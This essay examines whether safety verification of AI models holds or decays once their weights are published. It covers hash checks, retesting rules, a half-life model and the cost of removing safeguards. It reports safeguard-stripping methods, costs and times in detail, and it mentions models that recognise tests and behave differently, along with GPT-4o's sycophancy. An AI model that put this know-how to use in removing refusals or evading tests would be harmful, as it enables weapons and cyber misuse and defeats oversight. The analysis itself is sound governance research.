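# Whether verification of released AI weights lapses at once or decays over time

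## What is checked when an AI model is verified, and what release changes

Verification of an AI model means checking a claim about it, for example that it declines to help with building a weapon or that it lacks some dangerous ability. Usually a developer makes the claim and an outside party tests it. Some developers then publish the model online, where anyone can download and alter it. People who study AI governance disagree about how far the earlier test result still applies after that. On one view it lapses on the day of publication, because the tested model is then only one of many versions that people might be running. On another view it still partly applies for a while, since altering a model takes some effort and many users will never try. The disagreement depends on what a model consists of, what a tester examines and what a developer gives up by publishing.

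### Weights and safeguards

A large AI model consists mainly of numbers, called weights, that determine how it turns an input into an output. During training, a program repeatedly adjusts the weights until the model's outputs fit the training examples well. The language model gpt-oss-120b, which OpenAI published in August 2025, has 117 billion weights, according to the company's *Introducing gpt-oss*.

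Anyone who has a model's weights file can run, copy and change the model. A company can keep the file on its own computers and let customers send requests over the internet, or it can offer the file for download. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) describes several arrangements in between, including services that let customers adapt a model without receiving its weights. Released weights, also called open weights, are those anyone can download. Most such releases leave out the training data and the training code, so Bengio and colleagues prefer "open-weight" to the looser "open source".

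Developers have good reasons to release model weights. Training a leading model costs hundreds of millions of dollars, and a release lets people without that money study the model, build on it and run it on their own machines, so sensitive data stays with them. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) puts the best released models only several months behind the best that companies keep to themselves.

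AI models are trained in stages. The first stage, pre-training, uses the most computation and has the model process an enormous body of data. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (Casper, O'Brien et al., 2026) cites evidence that the model acquires most of its core knowledge during this stage. Later stages shape its behaviour. In one of them, refusal training, developers teach the model to decline harmful requests but leave in place the knowledge needed to answer them. A model that refuses to describe a dangerous procedure and a model that never learned it can give the same reply to a tester who simply asks, but they differ greatly once someone starts changing the weights.

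A safeguard is anything meant to stop a model from giving harmful help. Refusal training is one kind, and its effects are stored in the weights and copied with them. Other safeguards operate outside the model. A filter may screen each request before the model receives it, or each answer before the user sees it, and a company that hosts a model can also check who its customers are and close accounts. The UK AI Security Institute's *Managing risks from increasingly capable open-weight AI systems* makes the same distinction, stating that users can trivially disable the external safeguards but cannot easily separate the internal ones from the model.

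Fine-tuning is further training of a finished model on a comparatively small dataset. People use it for ordinary purposes, such as improving a model's grasp of a minority language or adapting it to legal drafting. Safeguard removal means deliberately changing the weights so that the model no longer refuses. According to the UK AI Security Institute, this is quick and cheap to do on released weights.

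### What a verifier does

In *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, Scher and Thiergart (2024) define a verification mechanism as any process or tool that gives one party "greater confidence that the other is following the agreed-upon rules", usually by exposing violations. They have governments in mind, above all the United States and China under a bilateral agreement.

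States would want such a mechanism because they do not trust each other. Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025) observe in *Verifying International Agreements on AI* that a state may be at a strategic disadvantage if it restrains its own AI development while its rivals carry on, so it may refuse any limit that it cannot see the others keeping. Restraint by one state may also do little for its safety. If careless development anywhere could help terrorists obtain weapons of mass destruction, the careful state still faces that hazard and has also weakened its own AI industry.

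Diplomacy is still at an earlier stage. Wu (2026) reported for the Associated Press, in *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety channel*, that in September 2026 the two governments agreed to set up a channel for AI-related incidents and scheduled an AI dialogue for November. Unlike an incident channel, a promise about which models each side will deploy needs a verifier. Shih, Song and colleagues (2026) argue in *US-China Verification of Frontier AI* that verification could widen the range of cross-border risks on which the two countries cooperate.

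Baker and colleagues, using terms from computer security, call the party whose compliance is in question the prover and the party that checks compliance the verifier. The prover may be a company or a government, and the verifier may be a government body or a third party. One of their sample rules requires a developer to test how much its most advanced models would widen access to weapons of mass destruction. If the results point to an unmanageable risk, the developer must reduce it, and show by further tests that it has done so, before deploying the model at large scale.

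To check a rule of this kind, the verifier tests one exact set of weights, the verified snapshot, and records its hash, a short fingerprint that changes if any part of the file changes. Later, the verifier asks for the hash of the model the prover is running. If the two hashes match, the prover is running the model that passed, so the earlier result still applies.

A dishonest prover could send the old fingerprint and run something else. To prevent this, Scher and Thiergart propose computing the hash inside a trusted execution environment, a protected area of a chip that can be restricted to code both sides have approved, and having the chip sign the result with its own private key. They consider this mostly solved in principle, but doubt that the chips of 2024 would withstand attack by a well-resourced state. Confirming a model's identity is a problem even for unpublished models, because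 developers often keep changing a model between giving it to outside testers and selling it.

A hash match shows only that two files are the same, not whether the tests measured the right thing. Scher and Thiergart treat secure hashing as a narrow technical job and good testing as a harder, long scientific one. Bengio and colleagues report that models now distinguish tests from real use more often, so a dangerous ability may go unnoticed before deployment.

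Any change to a file also changes its hash, which complicates checking once weights are public. Liu and Tsai (2026), in *What You Sign Is Not What You Run*, point out that people who run models on their own machines typically use a compressed copy, which stores each weight less precisely and so has a different hash from the original. They examined 198 of the most downloaded collections of such copies on Hugging Face, a site for sharing models. None documented enough for an outsider to rebuild its files exactly under their protocol. But in a trial on four of the collections, Liu and Tsai supplied two settings missing from the documentation and reproduced seven of eight files bit for bit on one common type of processor. For a released model, a matching hash is therefore good evidence that somebody is running the snapshot, but a mismatch may mean either tampering or only that the user wanted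 a smaller file.

Checking one copy of a model is not enough to verify how people use the model. Scher and Thiergart write that the verifier also has to know of every running copy and confirm that the agreed oversight applies to each. One approach they consider promising is to keep the weights inside a data centre and monitor that data centre closely, but this is no longer possible once the weights are published.

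### What release changes

Casper and colleagues list the features that make released weights hard to manage. Four of them bear directly on a test result.

Users can switch off safeguards that run outside the model itself. A developer may publish a content filter alongside the weights, and an honest business may want to use it, but anyone who downloads the weights can run them without it. If the verifier tested the model and filter together, the result does not cover the model alone. Tse, Galeev and colleagues (2026) conclude in *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* that safety training is the only protection still in force after release, and that the remaining risk therefore depends largely on whether that training survives further training by others.

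Users can also modify the weights themselves. Some do it to remove safeguards, and Casper and colleagues count thousands of text models fine-tuned for that purpose. Others remove safeguards by accident. Tse and colleagues cite research in which fine-tuning on common, harmless data weakened a model's refusals. Casper and colleagues hold that enough fine-tuning on enough data will undo any safeguard, and that the most a developer can hope for is to make harmful fine-tuning "sufficiently onerous". Much of the dispute over how long verification lasts is about whether developers can make removal onerous enough to stop a good share of the people who would otherwise try it. A test of refusals retains some meaning after release if they can, and very little if they can't.

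Nobody can recall copies of released weights. A hosting site can take a model down, which Bengio and colleagues consider a significant barrier to many casual misusers, but a motivated person can still find a copy stored or uploaded elsewhere. Likewise, the developer can publish a corrected version but cannot make anyone install it.

A company that hosts a model can look for patterns of abuse and act on them. Once people run the weights on their own machines, the developer can no longer see how they are used, and the verifier never can. A test result can therefore stop describing the models in use without anything alerting the people who rely on it.

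Two other items on the list make it harder to reconstruct events afterwards. Released models are often modified and redistributed several times, sometimes across jurisdictions, which makes it less clear who is accountable for a harm. Researchers also struggle to track how far a model has spread and what people do with it.

### A rollback and a release

Two OpenAI models show the difference. On 24 and 25 April 2025 the company rolled out an update to GPT-4o, then a model behind ChatGPT, and the update made it markedly sycophantic. The model flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them towards impulsive acts. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the company could see by Sunday 27 April that something was wrong. That night it changed the system prompt, the standing instructions that accompany every conversation, and on Monday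 it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours.

The update generally did well on OpenAI's standard evaluations, and the small group of users who tried it early seemed to like it. Some expert testers felt that the model's behaviour was slightly off, but the company had no deployment test for sycophancy and released the update. The tests had missed a fault in a model that nobody had tampered with. Because OpenAI ran the service, it could correct the mistake within days, first without changing the weights and then by replacing them.

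OpenAI gave up both remedies when it released gpt-oss-120b. It says the licence permits people to modify and redistribute the model, and they run it on their own or rented machines instead of through the company's programming interface. OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) acknowledges that determined attackers could fine-tune the released models to get past their refusals, and that the company would then be unable to add protections or revoke access. With this in mind, OpenAI's staff fine-tuned the model for biological and cyber misuse, as an attacker might, and the company's safety advisers concluded that even this version stayed below OpenAI's threshold for "High" capability in either field. By the time Casper and colleagues wrote, people were downloading the model from Hugging Face more than 3 million times a month. If a fault like GPT-4o's had been found then, OpenAI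 could have published a better version and urged people to switch, but those who preferred the faulty version or had not heard about the problem would have kept using it.

A developer that plans to release a model's weights can still test the model first. Tse and colleagues describe how the Chinese company Z.AI did this with GLM-5.3. Vetted security partners evaluated the model in controlled settings, then Z.AI widened access through a hosted service, and it published the full weights only after completing its safety evaluations.

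That sequence could take just three days. On Monday a verifier tests a model, finds that it refuses every dangerous request in the test set, and records the file's hash. On Tuesday the developer publishes the weights. On Wednesday someone unknown to the verifier is running a model that started from those weights. The result is two days old, no one has found a mistake in it, and the verifier's own copy would pass again. What can anyone conclude from that result about the model running on Wednesday?

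## Three ways a test result can stop being valid: by date, by gradual decay, by an event

How a test result stops being valid depends on the kind of result. It may expire on a set date, gradually become less likely to hold, or stop holding when a particular event occurs. Writers on AI testing use all three ideas, sometimes using one word for more than one of them, and much of the dispute over released weights comes from confusing them.

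### Date, decay and lapse

A result with a shelf life is valid until a fixed date. People may rely on it without retesting until then, but not afterwards, whatever has happened to the model in between. For example, New York City requires a yearly bias audit of AI tools that help make employment decisions (Brecker, Lins and colleagues, 2025, *AI Impermanence*). The rule is easy to apply because an inspector needs to know only the date of the last audit.

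A result decays when the probability that it still holds falls gradually, with no set date on which it expires. If the probability falls by the same proportion every day, the half-life alone describes the decay. This is the time the probability takes to halve. The best example is a model that keeps learning from its users after the test, so it resembles the tested model a little less each week.

A result lapses when something breaks a condition it depends on. A sealed blood sample is good evidence until someone opens it, whether that happens after five minutes or a year. A match in the hash check likewise counts for as much after a year as on the first day.

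A test result can lapse in a single event while an observer's confidence in it decays gradually. Suppose a sealed sample sits in an unguarded room. The seal is either intact or broken, but someone outside who cannot see it should grow less confident each day that it is intact, because there has been more time for somebody to break it. A verifier who can no longer observe a model's weights is in the same position.

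### Models that keep learning after the test

The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *When AI Systems Learn During Deployment, Our Safety Evaluations Break* (2026) explains how a test result could decay without anyone tampering with the model. Developers currently train a large model, freeze its weights, have it tested and then deploy it. Conversations with users don't change the weights, so the result remains valid until the developer ships a new version, which is then tested again. For these models, the paper is describing a lapse rather than gradual decay.

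Under continual learning, a model's weights would change while people use it. The initiative gives the example of an invented coding assistant, CodeBot, whose weights update whenever a user accepts, rejects or corrects a suggestion. Before launch, testers find that CodeBot refuses to write malware. Over the next six months, security researchers discuss software flaws with it for legitimate reasons, and it becomes better at exploiting them. Other users object to its refusals, often with good reason, and it learns that giving way usually satisfies people. It may also start to recognise the formal, systematic style of a test and behave more cautiously there than in ordinary use. The original test report no longer describes the current model, even though nobody has attacked it.

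The initiative says that such an evaluation "has a half-life" but gives no figure. A figure would depend on how fast the model changes and how much its refusals change with it. Constant re-testing has a drawback, since the model would also learn from the tests. One remedy the initiative suggests is a drift bound, a maximum distance that the model may move from its tested state before a new evaluation is due. The result would then lapse at once when the model exceeded the bound, rather than decay gradually. But measuring the distance requires access to the current weights. A cooperating company can give a verifier that access, while strangers who have downloaded a model have no reason to.

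In January 2026 the initiative wrote that continual learning at scale had not yet reached the leading models. Brecker and colleagues interviewed 26 specialists in late 2022 and concluded that, after assessment, AI systems change by accident, through updates or by design. Continual learning is change by design. Fine-tuning released weights is closer to an update, except that the person doing it is not the developer and may tell nobody.

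### Re-testing dates in current rules

The European Commission's *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (2025) is a voluntary way for developers to show that they are meeting their duties under the EU's AI Act. Its safety chapter, which applies to the most advanced models, requires a developer that signs to send regulators an updated safety report at least every six months for each of its most capable models on the market. The developer must also reassess its whole safety framework at least every twelve months.

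The six-month rule has exceptions. No update is due if the model's capabilities, its tendencies and what it has access to have not changed since the last report, if the developer will release a more capable model in less than a month, or if the model counts as at least as safe as one already assessed. The exception for unchanged models suggests that the drafters did not think time alone makes a report unreliable. They seem to have chosen six months as the time to check whether anything has changed.

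Besides setting a date, the Code requires the developer to update its report if it has reason to believe that the case for the model's safety has been seriously weakened. Events that can weaken the case include further training, new tools, more computation at the time of use, a serious incident involving a similar model, and a marked improvement in testing methods. If the developer itself is changing a model already on the market, it must finish the new assessment before customers get the changed version. The developer must also set out in advance the foreseeable conditions under which its safety case "would no longer hold", according to the Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter*, a web edition of the same text.

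Publishing the weights is one such event under the Code, because it ends the developer's duty to protect them against theft, as does securely deleting them. The six-month rule fits released models less well. Read literally, it could let a developer whose own file has not changed claim the exception even while thousands of altered copies circulate, although a serious incident involving one of those copies might still require the developer to update the report.

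Companies' safety policies have moved away from fixed testing dates. In the May 2024 version of its framework, Google aimed to evaluate its models after every three months of fine-tuning progress and every sixfold increase in effective compute, a measure that combines computation with better algorithms. Under its *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026), Google fully assesses a new model before its first external deployment. It does the same for a later version if that version's added capabilities are great enough to undermine the earlier case for its safety. Google also sets alert thresholds to flag a model that might reach a dangerous level before the next assessment. If progress speeds up, Google may test more often or adjust the thresholds.

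Under the version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* that took effect in May 2025, a model needed a comprehensive assessment once six months' worth of improvements had accumulated in fine-tuning and other elicitation methods (ways of drawing out what a model can do). Anthropic measured these improvements in calendar time because it did not yet have a metric for their effect, so the six months was a working guess about the rate of decay. The interval was originally three months. Anthropic lengthened it after one round of evaluations finished three days late, so that staff would not have to rush, according to the policy's version history (Anthropic, 2026).

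Under the version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) in force since July, the company publishes a risk report covering all its publicly deployed models every three to six months. It also publishes a separate analysis when it deploys a model significantly more capable than those it has already analysed.

### Does a result about a frozen model age?

*Version Drift*, from the newsletter tairc, argues that an evaluation "does not become invalid merely because time has passed", but loses value once people can no longer show that the current system is equivalent to the tested one. In a narrow sense, this is right for weights that never change, because anyone who puts the same requests to them with the same settings next year should get much the same answers, apart from some random variation.

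But people usually want to know whether anyone can get dangerous help from the model, rather than how it handles those particular requests. That depends on what people know how to do with the model as well as on its weights. Anthropic's 2025 rule covered existing models as well as new ones because staff expected better prompting, and better software for working through tasks in steps, to get more out of the same weights. They also had to forecast informally how much test results would improve before the next round. The European Commission's Code likewise asks developers to leave a safety margin for capability gains after the assessment.

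The same kind of progress can weaken refusals. People keep finding new jailbreaks, which are ways of wording or disguising a request so that a model answers something it would normally refuse. In 2024 Anthropic described plans to retrain the filters around its hosted models as new jailbreaks were discovered. A released snapshot gets no such updates, so its refusals stay the same as new jailbreaks appear.

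A test result can stop being valid because the world changes, even if the software does not. Brecker and colleagues give the example of Instacart, a grocery service that used a machine-learning system to suggest replacements for out-of-stock products. An assessment had found the system's predictions reliable, but in March 2020 their accuracy fell from 93% to 61% because the pandemic had suddenly changed how people shopped. A test of whether a model refuses harmful requests depends less on shopping habits, but it still depends on the conditions of use. A model that was safe as a chatbot may not be safe once someone connects it to laboratory equipment.

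A new test can also show that an old result was wrong from the start. Anthropic admitted that some of its early evaluations lacked basic techniques, such as letting the model reason step by step or taking the best of several attempts, though it thought it was unlikely to have substantially underestimated its models. Such mistakes are found only when somebody tests again, which is a good reason to set re-testing dates even where nobody expects a model to change.

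A frozen model's test result ages if it is a claim about what people can get the model to do. The company policies imply a timescale of months, but this is only a guess. This ageing happens whether the model is released or kept on a guarded server. Release adds a much faster process, in which other people change the weights.

### Which copy is the question about?

"Is the result still valid?" can mean at least three things once a model is public, and the answers differ.

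A hospital that runs a released model on its own computers needs to know whether its copy is unchanged. It can confirm this in moments by checking that the file's hash matches the original's, however many altered versions other people have made.

Some copies of a popular released model will almost certainly be altered within a short time, mostly because people compress or fine-tune them for innocent reasons. But the existence of altered copies is only weak evidence of danger, since most may still refuse whatever the original refused.

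For misuse, the important question is whether a given person can obtain a changed copy of the model, particularly one that no longer refuses. They may find a copy that somebody else has stripped of its refusals and published, or they may strip the model themselves. Whether a stripped copy is already online makes little difference to someone with the skill to make one, but it may determine whether someone without that skill can get one.

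People arguing about release often start with one of these questions but answer another. The test is still useful to the hospital even if someone alters the weights elsewhere, because nobody has altered the hospital's copy. A matching hash on one machine does not show that the model is safe to release to the public, since anyone could still make a stripped copy on another machine. For the stranger running the model on Wednesday, Monday's result shows how the model would respond if the stranger had left it unaltered, but gives no evidence about whether the stranger did.

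### How fast would a stripped copy appear?

A calculation with invented numbers shows how "it lapses at once" and "it decays over time" can both describe what happens after release. It covers only whether anyone can download a stripped copy, and leaves out people who strip the model privately.

Suppose N people hold the weights, and on any given day each of them has the same small probability p of publishing a stripped copy, independently of the others. The chance that one particular holder does not publish that day is 1 − p. The chance that none of the N holders does is (1 − p) multiplied by itself N times, and over t days it is (1 − p)^(Nt). When p is small this is very close to exp(−pNt), the standard formula for exponential decay. Setting it equal to one half and solving for t gives the half-life:

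half-life = ln 2 / (pN) ≈ 0.69 / (pN) days

With 10,000 holders, the results for four values of p are as follows.

| Daily chance per holder (p) | Half-life | Chance that no stripped copy is public after a week | After a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 10,000 | 0.7 days | 0.1% | practically zero |
| 1 in 100,000 | 7 days | 50% | practically zero |
| 1 in 1 million | 69 days | 93% | 3% |
| 1 in 10 million | 693 days | 99% | 69% |

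A holder with a 1 in 10,000 chance per day of publishing a stripped copy would do so about once in 27 years. With 10,000 such holders, the expected number of publications is one a day and the half-life is about 17 hours, which is "at once" for practical purposes. If the daily chance were a hundred times smaller, the half-life would be 69 days, and it would be natural to speak of decay. The formula is the same in both cases, so on this model "at once" means very fast decay.

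A verifier could use the curve to calculate how long it can rely on a test result. If it requires at least a 90% probability that no stripped copy is public, it can rely on the result for about 0.105/(pN) days, which is two and a half hours when p is 1 in 10,000 and ten and a half days when p is 1 in a million.

Making the safeguards more expensive or difficult to remove lowers p, and so lengthens the half-life, only if it deters people who would otherwise have published a stripped copy. Lengthening the half-life from 17 hours to 69 days requires deterring 99 of every 100 of them. Doubling the price does very little if nearly everyone who wants a stripped model can easily pay double. Popularity shortens the half-life. If the number of holders grows from 10,000 to a million, the half-life returns to 17 hours even at the lower p.

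Re-testing does not help here as it does with a model that keeps learning. The verifier can run Monday's tests again six months later on its own snapshot, and the snapshot will pass again, but that doesn't show whether a stripped copy is online. Searching the sites where people share models would be more useful. If a perfect search found nothing, the probability that no stripped copy is online would return to 100% and then start to decay again. A real search can miss copies, so it would restore only some of the lost confidence. If the search finds a stripped copy, the probability drops to zero permanently.

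The model's main weakness is the assumption that all holders are alike. The chance that no stripped copy appears is the product of each holder's chance of not publishing one, so a single factor near zero makes the whole product near zero. In the slow case, each of 10,000 holders has a 1 in a million chance per day of publishing a stripped copy, so the chance that one appears on the first day is about 1%. Adding one person who has already decided to strip the model and post it that evening raises that chance to nearly 100%. A researcher who estimated p by interviewing 1,000 of the holders would have about a 90% chance of missing that person.

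The verifier will not usually know whether such a person exists. If it puts the probability at q, the chance that no stripped copy is public after t days, once that person has had time to act, is roughly (1 − q) × exp(−pNt). The verifier's confidence drops by q almost immediately, then declines slowly as the more casual holders have more time to act. If q is one half, even a p of 1 in 10 million leaves the verifier with slightly less than even odds after the first day. Making removal harder can slow the later decline, but it reduces the first drop only if removal becomes hard enough to stop someone who has already decided to do it.

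## What it costs to remove the safeguards from released weights

How soon a copy without safeguards appears depends partly on how much work it takes to make one. People who think a refusal test lapses on release usually say that anyone can undo refusal training in minutes for a few dollars. Published experiments support both figures for small and medium-sized models. There is much less evidence about the largest released models, and most quoted prices cover only chip rental.

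### Prices from 2023 to 2026

In 2023 Simon Lermen, Charlie Rogers-Smith and Jeffrey Ladish removed the safety training from Meta's Llama 2-Chat 70B for less than $200 in computing costs. Hadley (2026), in *Guardrails Under Test*, reports that the model's refusal rate fell to about 1%. Toh and Jain (2026), in *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)*, cite this result and similar ones to argue that safety test results for a released model do not apply to versions that other people have modified.

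By July 2024 the price was about eighty times lower. In *Badllama 3*, Volkov (2024) removed the refusals from Meta's next generation of models on a single rented chip. With standard industry fine-tuning methods, the version with 8 billion weights took five minutes and cost less than 50 cents, and the version with 70 billion took 45 minutes and cost less than $2.50. Newer methods cut the time to one minute for the smaller model and 30 minutes for the larger one. Volkov also removed the smaller model's refusals in half an hour on a free cloud service.

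Volkov describes a fall in the computation needed to remove safeguards, from hundreds of GPU-hours in 2022 to tens in 2023 and minutes in 2024. (A GPU-hour is one hour of work by a GPU, the type of chip that runs most AI models.) The trend is rough because the models differ from year to year, but their size does not explain it. An earlier project in the same series took tens of hours on a model with 13 billion weights, while the 2024 project took 45 minutes on a model five times as large.

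Volkov expected costs to fall by another factor of two to ten in 2025, but it is hard to tell whether they did. Burzyński, Rossi and colleagues (2026), in *Discovering Jailbreaks via Curriculum of Models*, weakened the refusals of gpt-oss-120b for about $9, spending $4 on training and $5 on data. The training cost was 3.4 cents per billion weights, against at most 3.6 cents for Volkov's larger model, but the comparison is loose because the models have different designs and the groups used different training data. Computation is now so cheap that another tenfold fall would save less than $4.

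### The Financial Times test and others like it

In May 2026 the Financial Times used publicly available software to remove the safeguards from Meta's Llama 3.3 in less than ten minutes, without specialist hardware. The modified model then answered questions that the original had refused. The newspaper and Alice, a company that tests AI models for safety, also found that modified models, including a version of Google's Gemma 3, responded to prompts about biological weapons, malware and child exploitation. The newspaper's account appears in the Irish Times as *AI guardrails stripped from Meta and Google models in minutes*.

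The account omits the size of the Llama model, the number of prompts and any score for the quality of the answers. The test therefore shows that a newsroom could remove the safeguards, but not how completely it did so or how useful the modified model would be to a criminal.

The software's developer told the newspaper that he had removed the safeguards from Google's newer Gemma 4 within 90 minutes of its release. In 2024, by Volkov's count, a high-quality stripped version of Llama 3 70B took 20 days to appear online. The two intervals measure different things, since the first ended when one person had a working copy and the second when the public could download one. But if removing the safeguards from a verifier's model took 90 minutes, a stranger could be running a stripped copy the day after the model's release.

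A month before the newspaper's test, Alice published its own study, *Okay, Here is How to Build a Bomb* (Orr, 2026). The company removed the safeguards from six models and gave each one 110 dangerous prompts in six categories, from chemical weapons to phishing. The modified models complied with 96% to 100% of the requests. Nvidia's Nemotron went from refusing every prompt to refusing none. Orr, a co-founder of Alice, concludes that the strength of the original refusal training seems to make no difference to how well it resists removal.

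*Is Abliteration Getting Harder?* (2026), by other researchers, compared newer and older releases from several model families and found more variation. ("Abliteration" is a nickname for a widely used family of removal techniques.) After one such technique, the newer OLMo model kept many more of its refusals than its predecessor, the newer Qwen and Gemma models kept somewhat more, and the newer Mistral Small model showed no improvement. After a different technique, the newer Gemma model kept fewer refusals than the older one. So a developer's choices can apparently affect how much refusal survives a standard removal attempt, contrary to Orr's conclusion, but newer models are not always more resistant.

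### Data, skill and failed attempts

Volkov's prices leave out the cost of training data. Volkov already had two private collections from earlier projects, one of about 5,000 question-and-answer pairs and one of about 18,000. Anyone starting from scratch in 2024 would have had to write, buy or generate their own. This expense has also become small. Toh and Jain put the requirement at a few hundred examples, and Hadley notes that some techniques need no training data. Burzyński and colleagues spent $5 on data, slightly more than they spent on training.

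Removing the safeguards from models that fit on an ordinary computer takes far less skill than it used to. In NPR's *These AI models are free, private, and will never say 'no'*, Noam Schwartz, Alice's chief executive, says that removal was once a job for a senior data scientist at a leading AI company, and that anyone with internet access and a $400 laptop can now do it. Alice sells protection against this kind of misuse, so it has an interest in the threat looking large. But Kawin Ethayarajh, who teaches applied AI at the University of Chicago, similarly told the Financial Times that removal once took "a more informed and persistent actor" and is now much easier for the average person.

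Bengio and colleagues wrote in February 2026 that many users would lack the skill or the incentive to remove safeguards. Skill has since become less of a barrier, at least for smaller models. According to NPR, software that automates the removal has been gaining users since that month and needs only two lines of instructions. People can also download one of the thousands of models whose safeguards others have already removed, which takes even less skill. Many users may still lack the incentive, since making removal easier doesn't give them a use for a model without safeguards.

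Large models still take more resources. *White Box Attacks on the Best Open Weight Model* describes how a former quantitative trader, who had been studying AI safety for about a month, got past the refusals of Kimi K2.5, a model with about a trillion weights from the Chinese company Moonshot. The trader spent $650 on renting chips for two projects, only one of which concerned harmful requests. The trader estimated that doing both again would cost at most $150, so most of the money went on learning and mistakes. An AI coding assistant helped, but the trader doubted that it could have done the work alone. For example, it was poor at judging costs and did not notice that one step would occupy expensive chips for hours.

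Most published prices cover only the attempt that worked. If each attempt costs *c* dollars and succeeds with probability *s*, independently of the others, the average cost per success is *c*/*s*. If a beginner's attempts work one time in ten, a success at Volkov's price for the 70-billion-weight model would take about $25 and seven and a half hours of chip time on average. For a very large model at $150 an attempt, the same success rate would bring the average cost to $1,500.

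Chance also affects how well an attempt to remove safeguards works. *Is Abliteration Getting Harder?* includes a comparison of two small models in which the newer one resisted both removal techniques better. When the researchers repeated the experiment with a different random seed (the number that sets a program's random choices), the newer model's advantage under one of the techniques disappeared. Someone who wants a model without safeguards can therefore make several attempts and keep the best result.

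### Ability lost in the process

Researchers usually count safeguards as removed when the model attempts to answer harmful prompts. They give the model a list of such prompts, have a person or another program judge each reply, and report the share of prompts it did not refuse. Volkov warns that a model could score highly on this measure while producing gibberish. Hadley, who directs Tech Against Terrorism, distinguishes a model's willingness to help from the help it actually gives, and counts confident nonsense as no help. Alice's figures of 96% to 100% measure willingness.

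Volkov tested whether removing the safeguards had damaged the models by giving them exam-style multiple-choice questions, and they did almost as well as before. This is good evidence that the models kept most of their general knowledge, but weaker evidence about their ability to do long technical work, which requires keeping track of many steps and catching mistakes along the way.

Removing safeguards can also change behaviour unrelated to refusal. In *Abliteration Is Not a Scalpel*, Fafuła (2026) compared original models from two families with stripped versions on a harmless decision task. The original models refused none of their 10,800 decisions, so the differences did not come from the stripped models answering what the originals had refused. In both families, the stripped models differed in how optimistic their decisions were, gave longer justifications and used fewer words expressing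 uncertainty. Their stated confidence rose in one family and fell in the other, which Fafuła attributes to differences between the original models, because the removal method was the same.

Exam scores would not show whether a model expresses less doubt after its safeguards are removed. This change could matter to someone relying on the model for dangerous work, because its answers would be harder to check. The effect is hard to quantify, and someone who only wants a rude story or a phishing email would hardly notice it.

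The damage may be worse in the largest models. Hadley writes that removing safeguards at that scale has uncertain results and often makes the model perform worse. The former trader adds that the biggest models people had stripped with popular software and posted online by early 2026 were about a fifth of the size of Kimi K2.5 and still seemed to refuse about 30% of requests. That is one person's impression, but it suggests that the near-total compliance Alice measured does not necessarily extend to larger models.

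### Running the modified model

A model stripped of its safeguards is useful only to someone who can run it, and the hardware needed depends mainly on the model's size. Storing the weights takes roughly as many bytes of memory as the number of weights times the bits used for each one, divided by eight. At four bits per weight, a common level of compression, 8 billion weights take up about 4 gigabytes, 70 billion about 35, the 117 billion of gpt-oss-120b about 59, and a trillion about 500. Running the model takes some additional memory.

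A $400 laptop typically has 8 or 16 gigabytes of memory, so Schwartz's description fits only the smallest of these models. The former trader rented five high-end chips for $18 an hour to run Kimi K2.5. At that rate, eight and a half hours of use cost more than the $150 needed to repeat both projects, and a month of continuous use costs about $13,000. Most of the effort with Volkov's models went into removing the safeguards, but running a trillion-weight model costs more than removing its safeguards.

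Moonshot published the 2.8 trillion weights of its Kimi K3 model in July 2026. By the same calculation, they would need about 1,400 gigabytes. Hadley accepts that this is too much for an individual with a home computer, but calls it "a logistics barrier rather than a safety property". Once one organisation with enough hardware hosts a copy without the safeguards and sells access to it, others can use the model without having that hardware themselves.

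Prices for ordinary hosted models show how cheap such access could be. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) estimates in *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* that one attempt at a long simulated cyberattack costs about $85 with Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, $46 with GLM-5.2 from the Chinese company Z.AI, and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro, another Chinese model. These estimates use each developer's advertised prices. A host can charge so little because it shares its chips among many customers. A service selling a stripped model would need enough customers to do the same, and would also have to find a country or a data centre that tolerated it.

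### Large models that hardly refuse

Independent evaluations of the largest released models in 2026 give little idea of what it costs to remove safeguards, partly because the evaluators had little to remove. AISI found that safeguards barely hindered its cyberattack tests of GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro. DeepSeek's model occasionally refused a task, but AISI's testers got past these refusals by retrying a few times.

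The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI, 2026) reported more mixed results for GLM-5.2. CAISI found that the model will help develop software that exploits security flaws, and that it blocks fewer sensitive biological questions than the American models used for comparison. It seemed to resist jailbreaks better than other released Chinese models. CAISI adds that people who run the weights themselves can get around the safeguards however well the model resists jailbreaks.

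SaferAI, a non-profit that assesses AI risks, tested GLM-5.2 on offensive-cyber and dual-use biology tasks (dual-use means useful for both harmless and harmful purposes). The model refused none of them, according to The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn't*. Claude Opus 4.7, which Anthropic keeps on its own servers, refused so often that SaferAI could not finish the cyber test.

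Removing GLM-5.2's safeguards against offensive cyber work costs almost nothing, because the model has almost none. A verifier who tested its refusals in that field before the weights were public would have recorded a failure, so there would have been no pass to lapse or decay after release.

There is hardly any public evidence of what it costs to remove refusals from a very large model that has them. Hadley cites experiments from July 2026 in which researchers removed refusals from the trillion-weight Kimi K2, but wrote around the time of Kimi K3's release that nobody outside Moonshot could say how that model would respond to the same treatment. Hadley also knew of no major release whose developer had published an attempt to strip the safeguards from its own model. OpenAI came close when its staff fine-tuned gpt-oss-120b for misuse, but they wanted to find out how dangerous the model could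 become, not how much the change would cost an outsider.

The table sets the main figures side by side, in order of size.

| Model | Weights | Year | What the figure covers | Figure | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B | 8 billion | 2024 | Chip rental | 5 minutes, under $0.50 | Volkov |
| Llama 2 70B | 70 billion | 2023 | Computation | Under $200 | Toh and Jain |
| Llama 3 70B | 70 billion | 2024 | Chip rental | 45 minutes, under $2.50 | Volkov |
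| gpt-oss-120b | 117 billion | 2026 | Training and data | About $9 | Burzyński and colleagues |
| Kimi K2.5 | About 1 trillion | 2026 | Chip rental to repeat two projects (estimate) | At most $150 | *White Box Attacks on the Best Open Weight Model* |
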